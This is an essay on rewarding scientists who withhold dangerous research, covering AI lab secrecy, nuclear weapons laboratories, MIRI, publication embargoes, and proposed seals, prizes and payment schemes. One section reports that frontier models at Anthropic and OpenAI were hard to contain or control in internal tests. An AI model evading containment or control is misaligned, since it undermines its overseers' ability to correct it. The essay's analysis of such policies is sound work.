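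Anthropic published the model's system card in its own name, but *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 26 people. Those researchers got credit for showing that the model was dangerous. A future employer can't tell from their post which of them wanted to withhold it, if any did. An engineer who spent weeks persuading managers to delay a profitable release would look the same to outsiders as one who had argued for selling it. Companies also decide which papers their staff may publish, so an employee whose results stay secret may not have chosen to withhold them.

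The person who publicly represents a decision to withhold research can fare better. Clark was closely associated with withholding GPT-2, a decision many researchers ridiculed, and he later helped found one of the world's leading AI companies. In March 2026 he took charge of its new institute on the effects of AI on society. The episode evidently didn't ruin his career, although he was already a senior manager in 2019 and had skills that AI companies wanted. Leahy, who received a footnote and some kind words online, is a better test of what an individual gets for restraint because the choice was entirely his own.

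### Models that might stay inside the company

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models that were far more powerful than the ones they sold and that had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training such models. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

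OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

In its reply, Anthropic is right about an important difference from GPT-2. A language model that writes fake news is harmless until someone outside gets hold of it, so withholding it prevents the harm, but a model that its own developers struggle to control could do damage inside the company. Keeping such a model there would protect the public from misuse by customers. The company would still face the risk of damage, though, and it could use the model in its research while its competitors' customers did not have it. It could describe this as restraint, and an outsider who had never seen the model would struggle to tell whether the company had given anything up.

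## Careers built on unpublished work: weapons laboratories and AI research

Managers at an AI company can promote a researcher for secret work because they have seen the work, but a university or a rival company has to judge her on other evidence. American nuclear weapons laboratories have had this problem since the 1940s, and they developed a form of prestige that hardly depends on publication. But that prestige rewards people for making secret things, which is different from rewarding them for choosing not to publish.

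### How weapons designers earned their standing

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson had been an antinuclear activist before he moved to Livermore, California, in 1987, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*. He wanted to study the scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. He later did fieldwork at the other, Los Alamos. In a 2008 interview with the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, he recalled living in three houses over two years, going to a different church each Sunday and joining the laboratory's basketball and baseball teams. He had no access to secret designs, so his account rests on what he saw people do and what they told him.

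Until the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, the laboratories' main work was designing and testing new weapons. Designers competed to propose ideas, and Pentagon review committees chose the few that would be tested. A successful designer then worked for months with a large team of chemists, engineers and machinists. In the last weeks, people might work 80 hours a week and sleep on cots in their offices. The team then buried the device in the Nevada desert and watched their instruments from a control room. By the late 1980s a test could cost $50 million, and the country ran about 18 a year.

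A nuclear test did for a weapons designer much of what a paper does for an academic. Experts had picked the design over its rivals, and colleagues then saw whether it worked. This was stricter than peer review in one respect, because journal reviewers rarely see an experiment repeated before they accept a paper. National leaders couldn't check a warhead themselves, so they relied on the word of scientists whose credibility came partly from past tests.

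New designers served as apprentices until they got a test of their own. Before that, they needed a Q clearance, the government's permission to see nuclear weapons secrets. In a review of Gusterson's book *Nuclear Rites*, Yee (1998) highlights Gusterson's account of getting the clearance as a rite of passage.

Gusterson later called an essay on these scientists' prestige and creativity "The Death of the Authors of Death", a play on Roland Barthes's "The Death of the Author". Individual credit is easily lost in such a place, because each device was the work of a large team and the public usually hears only the name of the institution. The publisher's description of Gusterson's *Nuclear Rites*, for example, credits the MX missile's warhead to Livermore and names no designer. The crater that usually appeared within hours of an underground test was one of the few traces that a person without a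 security clearance could see, and some designers still liked to go back to Nevada and look at theirs.

### Credit that stays inside the fence

Secret work can help a scientist get another job if the new boss also has a clearance. In *Thomas Ramos*, an American Institute of Physics interview, the Livermore physicist recalls looking for a new position at the laboratory. In the 1980s he had written a classified history of its X-ray laser programme. He took it to Bruce Goodwin, an associate director, and asked whether Goodwin knew about it. Goodwin did, and Ramos went on to write a history of the weapons programme.

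Ramos couldn't have handed that document to a history department, and a designer who applied to a university in 1990 would have had a similar problem. Her best work was a test whose results she couldn't describe, and the colleagues who knew how good it was couldn't describe them either. A hiring committee would have compared any unclassified physics she had published on the side with the full output of physicists who did only unclassified work. Gusterson's interview doesn't cover designers who left, so it's unclear how many found this an obstacle. Secrecy also kept those who stayed from talking about their work at home, and some of their wives called themselves "science widows".

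The end of testing then removed designers' main way of earning standing. Gusterson found some bitterness among them that tests were now forbidden. The laboratories worried about how to train successors who would never get to test a design. In exchange for accepting the ban, they obtained more money than they had received for testing, and they spent much of it on simulations. Livermore and Los Alamos later competed to design a new bomb, the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Gusterson says this was partly "to give younger designers something to do". Livermore won and expected $100 million for a prototype, but Congress cancelled the funding.

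The weapons laboratories are an awkward precedent for rewarding restraint with prestige inside a closed institution. They show that people will work extremely hard for recognition from a few hundred colleagues. But designers earned that recognition by building devices, and one who thought of a terrible new weapon and kept quiet about it would have had no test to be recognized for. Once careers depend on a supply of new designs, the institution also has a reason to ask for more of them.

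### MIRI's private research

In 2018 the nonprofit MIRI made most of its research private by default. Its staff would publish a result only after deciding to, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. This reversed the usual practice in science, where researchers publish unless they have a reason not to. The next year, MIRI employee Buck Shlegeris persuaded Connor Leahy to withhold his copy of GPT-2.

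MIRI's *2018 update* (2018), published under the name of its director, Nate Soares, explains the decision at length. MIRI was trying to work out basic concepts for AI that people could reliably direct at chosen goals. Soares called this deconfusion, and thought it hard to predict where a new concept would lead. He compared two possibilities:

- Interval arithmetic is a way of calculating with upper and lower bounds, so that rounding errors can't grow unnoticed. It makes computers more reliable but no faster. If MIRI's ideas turned out to be like this, it should share them widely.
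- Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat, but it was central to the discovery of the methods that can. If MIRI's ideas were like this, publishing them might help someone build powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it.

Since nobody could tell in advance which kind of idea they had, Soares argued for delay, possibly a very long one.

He also said that several of the researchers, himself included, had noticed themselves flinching away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked. At MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group, people reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. This suggests that an open-publication norm can suppress work that a cautious person isn't sure about, but the evidence is only self-report from people who already favoured the policy.

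Danger was only part of Soares's case. He also wanted staff to spend less time writing papers and justifying their intuitions to outsiders. He thought other researchers wouldn't get much from half-formed ideas, and pointed out that Michael Faraday's notebooks were far less useful to physicists than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them. These may be sensible reasons for a small institute in a hurry, but they have nothing to do with restraint, and a scientist who disliked writing papers could have given the same ones. Soares was unusually frank about this. If he had mentioned only the danger, outsiders could not have told how much the other reasons mattered.

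### What secrecy cost MIRI

When the policy began, MIRI expected it to have substantial drawbacks. Attracting and judging new researchers would be harder, since fewer people could try working with MIRI first. Outside scientists would give it less feedback, and donors would struggle to tell whether its work was worth supporting. Collaborating with the few outsiders who cared about the same questions would also be harder.

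MIRI's hiring figures are a little disappointing. In 2017 it set a goal of hiring ten research staff over the next two years. By its 2018 fundraiser it had added two. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) put the number at three and predicted six to eight by the end of 2019. MIRI said its recruiting was going increasingly well. The figures don't show how much secrecy hurt hiring, because nobody knows how many people MIRI would have hired under an open policy.

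One of the three was Edward Kmett, already well known among programmers for his work on the language Haskell. Someone with an established reputation can do private research for a few years without much harm to their career, just as Enrico Fermi could withhold a paper in 1940. A new graduate who joined at the same time risked having little public work to show for those years.

MIRI kept publishing some research outside its private projects. In 2018 it was expecting a paper on "The Inner Alignment Problem" by Evan Hubinger and four others. The paper came out in 2019 as *Risks from Learned Optimization* and became one of the best known in AI safety. Hubinger later moved to Anthropic, where he led a team. People who spent those years on the private projects had no comparable publication from that work.

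At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that the private research had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI later shifted towards policy and public argument, and Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky published a bestselling book in 2025. Most ambitious research fails, so the failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake. But it left the people who had worked on the research worse off than academics whose projects fail in public, because a published failure can still demonstrate skill. If the work had been published, other researchers might also have spotted the problem earlier or found a use for parts of it.

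### Google DeepMind's publication rules

MIRI never depended much on academic prestige, but the large AI companies once used it to recruit. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that for a decade they attracted academics with high pay and a promise to let them continue publishing. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the leading companies began asking staff to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

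On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's summary of the story, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), says that some papers now faced a six-month embargo and that researchers needed several approvals to publish. The company blocked other papers altogether. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports a researcher's worry that being unable to publish is a "career killer".

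Six months is a long time in this field. On Heesen's assumption about random timing, a rival who needs a year on average has a 39% chance of publishing the same result within six months. If faster progress cuts that average to three months, the chance rises to 86%. A DeepMind researcher whose rival publishes first may have a dated draft in the company's files, but like GCHQ's cryptographers, she depends on her employer to release it.

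DeepMind replied that it was committed to advancing AI research and that its new policies would preserve its teams' ability to publish, according to *Shifting Tides*, a blog post on joshuaberkowitz.us, and other accounts. The company was still publishing a great deal. A person close to it also told the *Financial Times* that the changes would help researchers who had been frustrated by spending time on papers that the company then refused to release. Researchers who know early that a project will stay secret can at least decide whether to work on it.

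Prestige from open work still mattered to DeepMind. Its head, Demis Hassabis, and his colleague John Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize six months earlier for AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* notes that more than two million researchers in 190 countries had used it. A junior colleague whose paper is under embargo can't build a reputation through open work like this.

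Google also had reason to worry about openness, because competitors, including OpenAI, had built their products on its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. One DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that the company wouldn't release something like that paper now. The paper's eight authors became famous and all left Google, several of them to start companies, though one has since returned. Publication gave them a reputation they could take anywhere, which weapons designers lacked.

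### Safety or commercial advantage

To outsiders, Google's six-month embargo on publishing AI methods looks much like restraint. Google's Project Zero also delays publishing the software flaws it finds, but it tells the vendor about them immediately. An embargo on an AI method helps nobody outside Google, which can keep using the method.

It's sometimes harder to tell whether a company is withholding research for safety or for its own benefit. Sherwood News reports that DeepMind held back research showing weaker performance by Google's models and research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Withholding the first kind protects Google's reputation, but it's hard to see a safety argument for it, since customers would benefit from knowing. The safety argument is stronger for a paper on how to attack a rival's chatbot, because criminals could use it before the rival fixed the problem. The person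 close to DeepMind said that the company didn't block papers on security vulnerabilities and published them under a responsible disclosure policy. The best evidence on that point would be whether and when OpenAI received the findings.

An employer's reason for suppressing a paper may make no difference to the researcher, since her list of publications has the same gap whether the employer was protecting a trade secret or preventing an attack. If hiring committees began giving credit for papers suppressed to prevent attacks, every company would have a reason to claim that its trade secrets were dangerous to publish, and its staff would have no reason to object.

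Companies have since also tried to control what some outsiders publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside testers of their models published, because they were worried about trade secrets. Two days later, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced terms under which it couldn't veto reports by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, but could require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups that let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for delays.

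Those terms are reasonable if the redactions really are narrow. Evaluators with inside access are among the few outsiders who could confirm that a company withheld something for safety and not to protect a product, but they are of little use for that if they can't publish unwelcome findings. Evaluators also have research careers, and a group that has to ask permission for each paper will probably find it harder to recruit.

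Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes a broader study that found the AI industry was withholding key information. The study measured what companies disclose, so it doesn't show why they withheld the rest.

### Publishing the result and keeping the tool

Some staff at AI companies can still earn great public credit without revealing how their employer's systems work. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced on Twitter, without a preprint or journal article, that he had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, notes that Alpöge has a doctorate in mathematics, has worked at Anthropic since 2024, and used its model Claude Fable 5. The post had more than 39 million views by 27 July.

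This worked because a counterexample is easy to check. The mathematician Terence Tao called this one extremely quick to verify, so readers didn't need to trust Alpöge or inspect the model. Anthropic could keep its training methods secret while its employee took the credit, and the result was excellent publicity for the model.

Few results in AI safety can be proved by posting a short formula. An engineer who discovers a better way to train a model, but keeps it secret because the method might be dangerous, has no such way to prove the discovery.

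### What NeurIPS accepts

Researchers could still earn credit at a conference for some of this work without making every part of it public. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, rejects papers that lack a required checklist. In the 2025 version, authors state whether they provide open access to the data and code. They may answer no if they explain why, and reviewers can't reject a paper simply for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as in a new open-source benchmark.

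NeurIPS expects more on reproducibility, which is a separate item. Researchers may limit access to a closed model they write about, for example to registered users, but they can't simply announce their results. Other researchers should have some way to reproduce or verify them, such as a detailed description of the method or supervised access to the model.

The NeurIPS item on safeguards covers models and data with a high risk of misuse. Authors should describe their precautions for responsible release, such as usage rules, restricted access or safety filters. NeurIPS recognises that effective safeguards are difficult to provide and asks for an honest effort.

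A researcher who withholds a dangerous model can still publish an ordinary paper at NeurIPS, but she can't get much extra credit for withholding the model. The checklist's safeguards item mainly covers what authors release, and a company that keeps its code private to protect a product can also answer no to the open-access item. USENIX Security's ethics rules require more of authors on this point.

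### What hiring and tenure committees see

There is very little direct evidence on how hiring and tenure committees treat work they can't read. Secret research probably rivals any other major part of science in hours worked, but few historians have the clearances to study it, and those who do can't freely publish what they find.

Large physics experiments offer a partial comparison. Their papers may list hundreds or thousands of authors, so the list doesn't show what any one person did. Universities deciding whom to hire or promote therefore turn to informal channels, such as what senior members of the experiment say about a candidate. This makes a young physicist dependent on whoever knows her work. Secret research makes the problem worse, because a referee may be able to say that a candidate is brilliant but not what she did. A committee can't compare that letter with equally warm letters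 about other candidates.

Universities sometimes give full credit for a document that the public can't read. Many let a doctoral student embargo a thesis for a year or more, such as while a patent is pending. The examiners have read it, the university holds a dated copy, and the degree counts the same as any other. But an embargoed thesis usually becomes public eventually. It also helps only at the start of a career, since the next committee will want papers.

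Britain comes closest to having a formal rule for crediting unpublished work. The Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that helps decide how much public money each university gets for research, accepts confidential reports alongside books and papers. Under the rules for the 2021 assessment, the author had to have lodged the report during the assessment period with the body to which it was confidential, and the expert assessors had to be able to read it.

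The assessment rates universities' research by subject. It doesn't directly give anyone a job or a promotion, but it gives departments a reason to value staff whose reports will score well. The category suits an engineer who writes a private report for a company or a ministry. A biologist who finds something dangerous on her own and tells nobody would get no credit for the discovery under these rules, because she has lodged no report.

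## Proposals to reward restraint, and how they could be gamed

Researchers who withhold a dangerous result get almost no credit for it. Proposals to change that include a seal of approval for careful laboratories, prizes, a confidential review that hiring committees could trust, and cash payments for keeping an idea secret. Hardly anyone has tried using these to reward withholding results, so the arguments are mostly about how people would respond.

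### NTI's seal of approval

Indira Nath and Jaime Yassif described the seal in a 2018 paper for NTI, the nonprofit that had noticed how few incentives scientists have to hold back. They suggested that suppliers of synthetic DNA, collections of pathogen samples, journals and other organisations that biologists depend on could serve only researchers with the seal, or serve those researchers faster. To earn it, a laboratory might assess the risks of each new project, train its staff in biosecurity, buy DNA only from companies that follow good screening practice, and publicly pledge to consider dual-use risks before publishing.

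Nath and Yassif also suggested that national academies of science consider the seal when choosing new members. This was the boldest part of the plan, because election to an academy is one of the honours scientists want most, and candidates usually decide what their laboratories publish.

The two authors acknowledged that no organisation had the staff to check whether laboratories complied. They also recognised that refusing service to everyone without a seal would be simple, but scientists might find it draconian. Faster service for seal holders would be more acceptable to scientists but hard to arrange. The pledge was also weak, since a laboratory could consider a paper's risks, as promised, and still publish it.

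A later list of possible requirements, NTI's *Biosecurity Seal of Approval*, was stricter. Institutions would formally review research before publication if it involved certain risky experiments, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. Under a "no undercut" principle, if one organisation rejected research because of its risks, another would not publish it without specific consultation. At present, if one journal rejects a paper as too dangerous, the author can submit it to another, whose editor may never learn of the first decision. The principle would close that gap, but one overcautious editor could then hold up a harmless paper everywhere.

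The seal gradually moved away from individual scientists. At NTI's London meeting in April 2019, participants proposed giving it to facilities that manage biological risks well, so that funders and collaborators would prefer them. In June 2022, NTI still described the seal as a pilot project to change scientists' incentives. By the 2023 meeting, NTI was calling it a seal for DNA synthesis providers. In February 2024, NTI launched IBBIS (NTI, 2024), which grew out of the same initiative and now controls access to the Paraphrase Project's data. The initiative's 2025 meeting focused on DNA screening, AI in biology and mirror life.

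The change was sensible because there are far fewer DNA companies than biologists, and an inspector can test a company by sending it a suspicious order. No similar test can show whether a virologist would withhold a result she hasn't found yet. But a seal for companies doesn't change the rewards for publishing, which were the original problem.

### Prizes for restraint

No major scientific prize seems to have gone to anyone for not publishing a result. The closest recent example is the Ctrl-Z Award. The Center for Scientific Integrity (2026), the parent organisation of the website Retraction Watch, gives it to scientists who find and correct serious errors in their own published work.

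The first junior winner, Alyssa Smith, was finishing her doctorate and looking for a job when she found a fatal error in the code that had collected her data. A new analysis supported her original findings, but the changes were so large that the journal had to retract the paper. The senior winner, Kate Laskowski, investigated data from a collaborator and found that he had fabricated them. She lost three papers and thought her career might be over.

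The award shows that scientists will honour someone for giving up credit. It is also much easier to judge than a prize for secrecy would be, because anyone can read the retraction notice, see which paper the winner lost and check the reason. Smith said her first instinct, which she had to overcome, was to make sure that as few people as possible knew. A scientist with a dangerous result is supposed to follow that instinct, so a prize committee would need some way to find out that she had withheld it.

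Some older honours cover responsibility more broadly. AAAS's *About the Award* describes a $5,000 prize for scientific freedom and responsibility from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the largest general scientific society in the US. It can go to people who act to protect public health and safety, which could include someone who suppressed a dangerous result. But the other examples are mostly public acts, such as drawing attention to the effects of a technology. AAAS also accepts self-nominations, which would help a scientist whose restraint nobody else knew about and, equally, someone who had made the story up.

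The US government has also mentioned responsibility when honouring great scientists. The citation for Paul Berg's 1983 National Medal of Science, given in NSF's *Paul Berg*, praises his discoveries and then his "deep concern" for the safe and humane use of recombinant DNA in medicine. Maxine Singer, a biochemist who had helped to organise the Asilomar conference, received similar praise in 1992, according to NSF's *Maxine F Singer*. Both citations put the science first. A committee that wanted to encourage younger researchers would have to honour people without a famous discovery.

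Outside science, one prize has rewarded restraint directly. The Future of Life Award went to Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who helped stop his submarine from firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Other officers had seen what he did, and decades later it was safe to tell the story. He had died by the time he received the award, which limits its value as a model for influencing careers.

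### A certificate for work that committees can't read

A confidential review might help researchers who will never win a prize. Imperiale and Relman proposed much of what it would need, though they were thinking about safety, not jobs. They wanted a group of scientists, policy and security specialists, and members of the public to decide which results need controls and who may see them. The group's members would probably need security clearances. They thought scientists, especially in other countries, might not trust a government to hold the material, so they suggested that scientific societies or the InterAcademy Partnership, an international network of academies, hold it instead.

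Such a group would learn most of what a hiring committee wants to know. It could state in a short letter that a candidate had finished an important piece of work by a certain date, that the evidence was sound, and that she had withheld the work on the group's advice. It could also grade the work, as British assessors grade confidential reports. The letter could help a candidate while her result was still secret, unlike the acknowledgment that Gregory Breit planned for physicists in 1940, which would have appeared only when their papers did.

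But the grades would be hard to trust. Reviewers who have just asked a young scientist to give up her best paper will feel they owe her a good letter, and if every letter is glowing, hiring committees will ignore them. One group could decide whether to withhold the work and another could grade it, but then more people would have to read it. There may also be too few cases to set a standard. A panel that sees three results a year, each in a different field, has little to compare them with. Imperiale and Relman had heard the objection that dangerous results are rare enough to handle one at a time, but they expected the number to rise.

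### Bad IDEA

Two people who worked out a payment scheme in some detail named it a bad idea themselves. *Bad Information Hazard Disclosure for Effective Altruists (Bad I.D.E.A)* appeared on the forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Its authors spent four hours on armchair thinking and two on discussion, and did no literature review. They wanted to pay researchers for silence without collecting their secrets in advance. In their scheme:

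1. A researcher who discovers an information hazard writes a description of it, preferably a long one.
2. She calculates a cryptographic hash of the description and sends only the hash to IDEA, the body that runs the scheme.
3. If the hazard later becomes public, she sends IDEA the description. IDEA hashes the text and checks that the two hashes match.
4. IDEA estimates how dangerous the hazard is and pays her.
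5. IDEA deletes the hash and the description.

She can also ask for money while the hazard is still secret. IDEA then reads the description, pays her, and deletes the text but keeps the hash.

One of the authors, niplav, in *niplav's shortform*, gives a formula for the payment:

payment = (*d* × *t*) / *n* + *p* × √*d*

Here *d* is the danger, *t* is the time between the discovery and the claim, *n* is the number of people who found the hazard, and *p* is the probability that someone else would have discovered it. The payment rises with the danger and with the time the researcher waits. It falls as the number of finders grows, to discourage her from sharing the idea. Other things being equal, it is slightly lower for an obscure hazard than for an obvious one, so that people have less reason to search for dangers that would otherwise have stayed unknown.

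Suppose a hazard's danger is rated 100, two people found it, and one of them waits four years. If the chance of independent discovery was 80%, her reward is 100 × 4 / 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 208. If the chance was 10%, her reward is 201, so the term meant to discourage searching hardly changes it.

The proposal also includes a version that punishes searching, in which the last term becomes a deduction of (1 − *p*) × √*d*. In the same example, the payments would be 198 and 191. If only one person had found the obscure hazard, the deduction would be 9 and her reward would grow by 100 a year, so the reward would exceed the deduction after about five weeks. The figures depend on the units, but the reward always keeps growing while the deduction stays the same. The equations were meant only as pointers, not as a finished design.

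The formula has a deeper problem with obscure hazards. A researcher's silence could protect everyone for decades if nobody else is ever likely to find the hazard, but it gains a few months at most if five other laboratories are about to find it. The payment grows with time and shrinks with the number of finders, so it is rightly far larger in the first case. But this also makes obscure hazards the most profitable ones to look for, and the last term, which is meant to discourage such searches, soon becomes too small to matter. A single payment can hardly reward silence about obscure hazards properly without also encouraging people to look for them.

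Someone could also exploit the hashes, which are free to make, by writing a thousand vague guesses about dangerous discoveries, depositing a hash of each and revealing only the few that came true. A fee for each deposit would limit this. IDEA couldn't reliably count the finders, since two people who describe the same idea in different words produce unrelated hashes. Payment usually comes when the hazard becomes public, so a depositor who needed money could leak it anonymously. The option of early payment removes most of that temptation, but then IDEA has to read descriptions of hazards that are still secret.

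The paper concludes that the scheme's disadvantages probably outweigh its advantages in biosecurity. It reaches the opposite conclusion for research on AI capabilities (work that makes AI systems more powerful), because researchers in that field share hazardous ideas so freely, for instance by posting them on a public preprint server.

They didn't explain the contrast further, but there is a reasonable case for it. AI companies already pay people very well to look for more powerful methods, so a modest reward for silence would prompt little extra searching. Few biologists are trying to find the deadliest possible virus, and a reward could noticeably increase their number. The case for AI looks weaker now that the largest companies keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, because their staff could claim the reward for silence their employers already required.

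### Paying people to look for hazards

Any reward for withholding hazards may encourage people to find more of them, because searching is profitable on average when the prize multiplied by the chance of success is larger than the cost. If a search costs $50,000 and the prize for keeping a hazard secret is $80,000, a laboratory that is sure to find one makes $30,000. A laboratory that succeeds only half the time loses an average of $10,000 per search, but a prize of more than $100,000 would make its searches profitable too.

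AI can make it very easy to produce a dangerous result to withhold. Fabio Urbina's team used it to predict thousands of toxic molecules in hours. If a committee rewarded researchers for withholding predictions like these, almost any prize would justify the search. If it required proof that the molecules were toxic, someone would have to make them.

It is hard to set the prize low enough that it doesn't encourage researchers to look for more results to withhold. A researcher who cares only about credit will withhold a result only if the prize is worth at least as much to her as publishing. But she normally does research only if she expects the credit for publishing to justify the work. A prize large enough to persuade her to withhold one result would therefore normally justify the work of finding another.

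A smaller reward can still work for scientists with a conscience. Suppose publishing a result is worth 100 to a scientist, finding it took work she values at 60, and she would give up 50 to avoid causing harm. A reward of 55 makes withholding worth 105 to her, which is more than she would get from publishing. Someone who looked for a hazard only to collect the reward would put in 60 and get back 55. So a reward should add to a scientist's conscience rather than replace it, and Leo Szilard's proposed supplement to young physicists' salaries was perhaps closer to the right size than a grand prize would be.

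Another safeguard would be to reward restraint only when the researcher found the hazard by accident. Imperiale and Relman expected some dangerous results to come unexpectedly from experiments that had already passed a careful review. That review would record what the scientist had meant to study, so a committee could exclude anyone who had set out to find a hazard. This would exclude some deserving people, such as security researchers whose job is to look for weaknesses, but those researchers can usually earn credit through coordinated disclosure.

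### False claims

Suppose that 100 people claim a reward for withholding something dangerous, and 10 of the claims are real. Even if reviewers accept all 10 real claims and reject 90% of the false ones, they will also accept 9 of the 90 false claims. They will then reward 19 people, of whom 9, or 47%, had nothing dangerous to withhold.

Better reviewers could bring the share of undeserving winners below 10%, but only if they accepted no more than one of the 90 false claims. A generous prize would also attract more false claims. If only 10 of 1,000 claims were real, the original reviewers would accept 99 false ones, and 91% of the winners would be undeserving. A scientist who had won the prize would then probably not have withheld anything dangerous.

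Most of the false claimants could be sincere, since people who have kept a secret for years have some reason to overrate it. Stephen Arnon seems to have believed that no antitoxin worked against his botulinum toxin. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a collection of 11 interviews by a careers charity, one biosecurity expert says they are generally "pretty unimpressed" by the secrets that colleagues share.

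The reviewers would also have to judge how dangerous each real hazard was. Bad IDEA suggests a rough estimate that combines the number of people able to misuse an idea with the damage they could do. If a reviewer multiplied the two and overestimated each tenfold, the result and the main part of the payment would both be a hundred times too high.

A committee could reduce false claims by letting a qualified sceptic test the evidence. For a mathematical result or a software exploit, a zero-knowledge proof might verify the claim without revealing the method. In biology, the sceptic would need the sample, and every test would bring the hazard into one more laboratory.

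### Drawing attention to the secret

A prize brings prestige only if people hear about it, but even a vague citation draws attention to the dangerous idea and helps thieves work out whose computer to break into. If the committee announces nothing, the winner gets money but very little credit. One expert who spoke to 80,000 Hours worries that merely acknowledging a possible harm can be the most dangerous disclosure, and points out that in the early 1940s even the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret.

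Another expert in the same collection thinks that people exaggerate this danger. The expert argues that dramatic stories about garage-built superviruses inspire attackers, while an honest account of the years of work and the likely failure puts them off. That may be true of lone amateurs, but a government laboratory would be harder to discourage. If the expert is right about dramatic stories, prize citations would probably be a particularly bad way to spread news of dangerous work, because they are supposed to make the winner's work sound remarkable.

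A committee could announce winners in groups, without naming their fields, or wait ten years to announce them. A group announcement would hide each winner's subject fairly well if the winners came from many fields. Waiting would be safer, but a postdoc needs the credit before her next job application.

### Building a store of dangerous ideas

A body that rewards withheld results will gradually collect them. The scheme in Bad IDEA avoids this better than most, since IDEA holds only hashes until somebody makes a claim, and deletes the descriptions afterwards. But Bad IDEA acknowledges that assessors might remember what they had read, and that malicious people could try to recruit them. A panel that read about ten real hazards a year would have read about 100 after a decade, which would make its members very attractive targets for spies.

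The paper lists some remedies that it describes as unrealistic, including drugs to erase the assessors' memories and AI systems trained to estimate the danger. The AI assessor now seems less far-fetched, since a language model can read a document and keep no memory of it afterwards. Someone would still have to secure the computer and decide whether to trust the model's judgment, and a claimant could rewrite her description until the model scored it highly.

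Imperiale and Relman accept that no computer system is perfectly secure, but argue that slowing access to dangerous information is better than making it freely available at once. This is a good argument for storing a result that its author would otherwise publish, but a poor one for storing a result she would have kept to herself, because she has to write it down and hand it over to be rewarded.

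### Favouring people who are already trusted

Reviewers who can't check a claim properly will fall back on the claimant's reputation. During the H5N1 dispute, when officials wanted to share the missing details only with responsible scientists, the Federation of American Scientists' *Dual Use Research* asked who would decide which scientists were responsible. It questioned whether credentials or a clean criminal record could show this, since a skilled, prize-winning professor with a Harvard education isn't necessarily more trustworthy than someone less distinguished. An unknown biologist in a small laboratory would have the most trouble getting a certificate, despite having the most to gain from it.

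Secrecy can also become a source of status. One of the 80,000 Hours experts says that a small number of people in biosecurity have used concerns about information hazards to gain a great deal of power. The expert likes most of them, but says they make too many mistakes on subjects where outsiders can check their work to deserve so much trust. The complaint is anonymous and names nobody, so readers can't check it. Still, rewarding secrets would likely have this result, because the people judging the secrets would control a valuable honour and no outsider could show that they had judged badly.

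The seal has a different bias, towards rich institutions. NTI's list of requirements includes a designated oversight committee, annual training and, for staff who handle the most dangerous pathogens, drug tests, background checks and psychological checks. A large American university already has staff to do much of this work. A laboratory in a poor country might be just as careful but lack the money to meet the requirements. The participants at the 2019 meeting saw this problem and wanted pilots to include organisations in low- and middle-income countries.

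### Rewarding safer choices instead

Rewarding something other than the secret would reduce several of these problems. For example, scientists could get credit for asking for advice early, before they have a dangerous result to withhold. At the 2019 meeting, participants suggested a way to show funders and journals how researchers had identified and managed risks from the start of a project. Researchers could include a dated record of the consultation in a grant application. The record would describe a plan, which is usually less dangerous than a finished method. Early consultation would also meet a need, since one of the 80,000 Hours experts, who works in government, says academics struggle to find safe ways to share sensitive information.

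If consultations counted towards promotion, ambitious scientists would game the system by asking for advice about everything, including harmless projects, and reviewers would have less time for the worrying ones. A university could instead require consultation before funding risky work and give no extra credit for doing it more often, but consultation would then be another compliance rule, with little prestige attached. A scientist may also hesitate to describe her best idea to experts who could be her rivals.

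Funders could also reward scientists who choose a safer experiment. NTI's *Guidance for assessing biosecurity and biosafety risks* advises funders to review risks only for shortlisted proposals, after judging their scientific merit. At that point, a funder could offer the same grant, or a slightly larger one, for a safer version. Readers can check some safer choices in the published paper's methods section. For example, one of NTI's listed requirements is that researchers who aren't studying pathogens use equivalent genes from harmless organisms instead of pathogen DNA.

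If a funder gives scientists a bonus for replacing a dangerous experiment with a safer one, a scientist could propose a frightening experiment she never meant to do and collect the bonus for dropping it. The funder can prevent this by judging only how safe the final design is, so that someone who planned a safe experiment from the beginning does equally well. The safer experiment may also answer a less interesting question. A study of a weakened virus might not show how the dangerous virus behaves, and the scientist who ran it would still be competing for jobs with people who had studied the dangerous one.

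Defensive work, such as vaccines, detection methods and better DNA screening, is the easiest to reward. Scientists can publish it, others can test it, and prize committees and journal editors already know how to judge it. A researcher who has found a hazard could keep it secret and build her reputation on the countermeasure. The 2019 meeting's proposal for "biosecurity by design", a search for technical ways to make new biotechnologies safer, would have supported such research.

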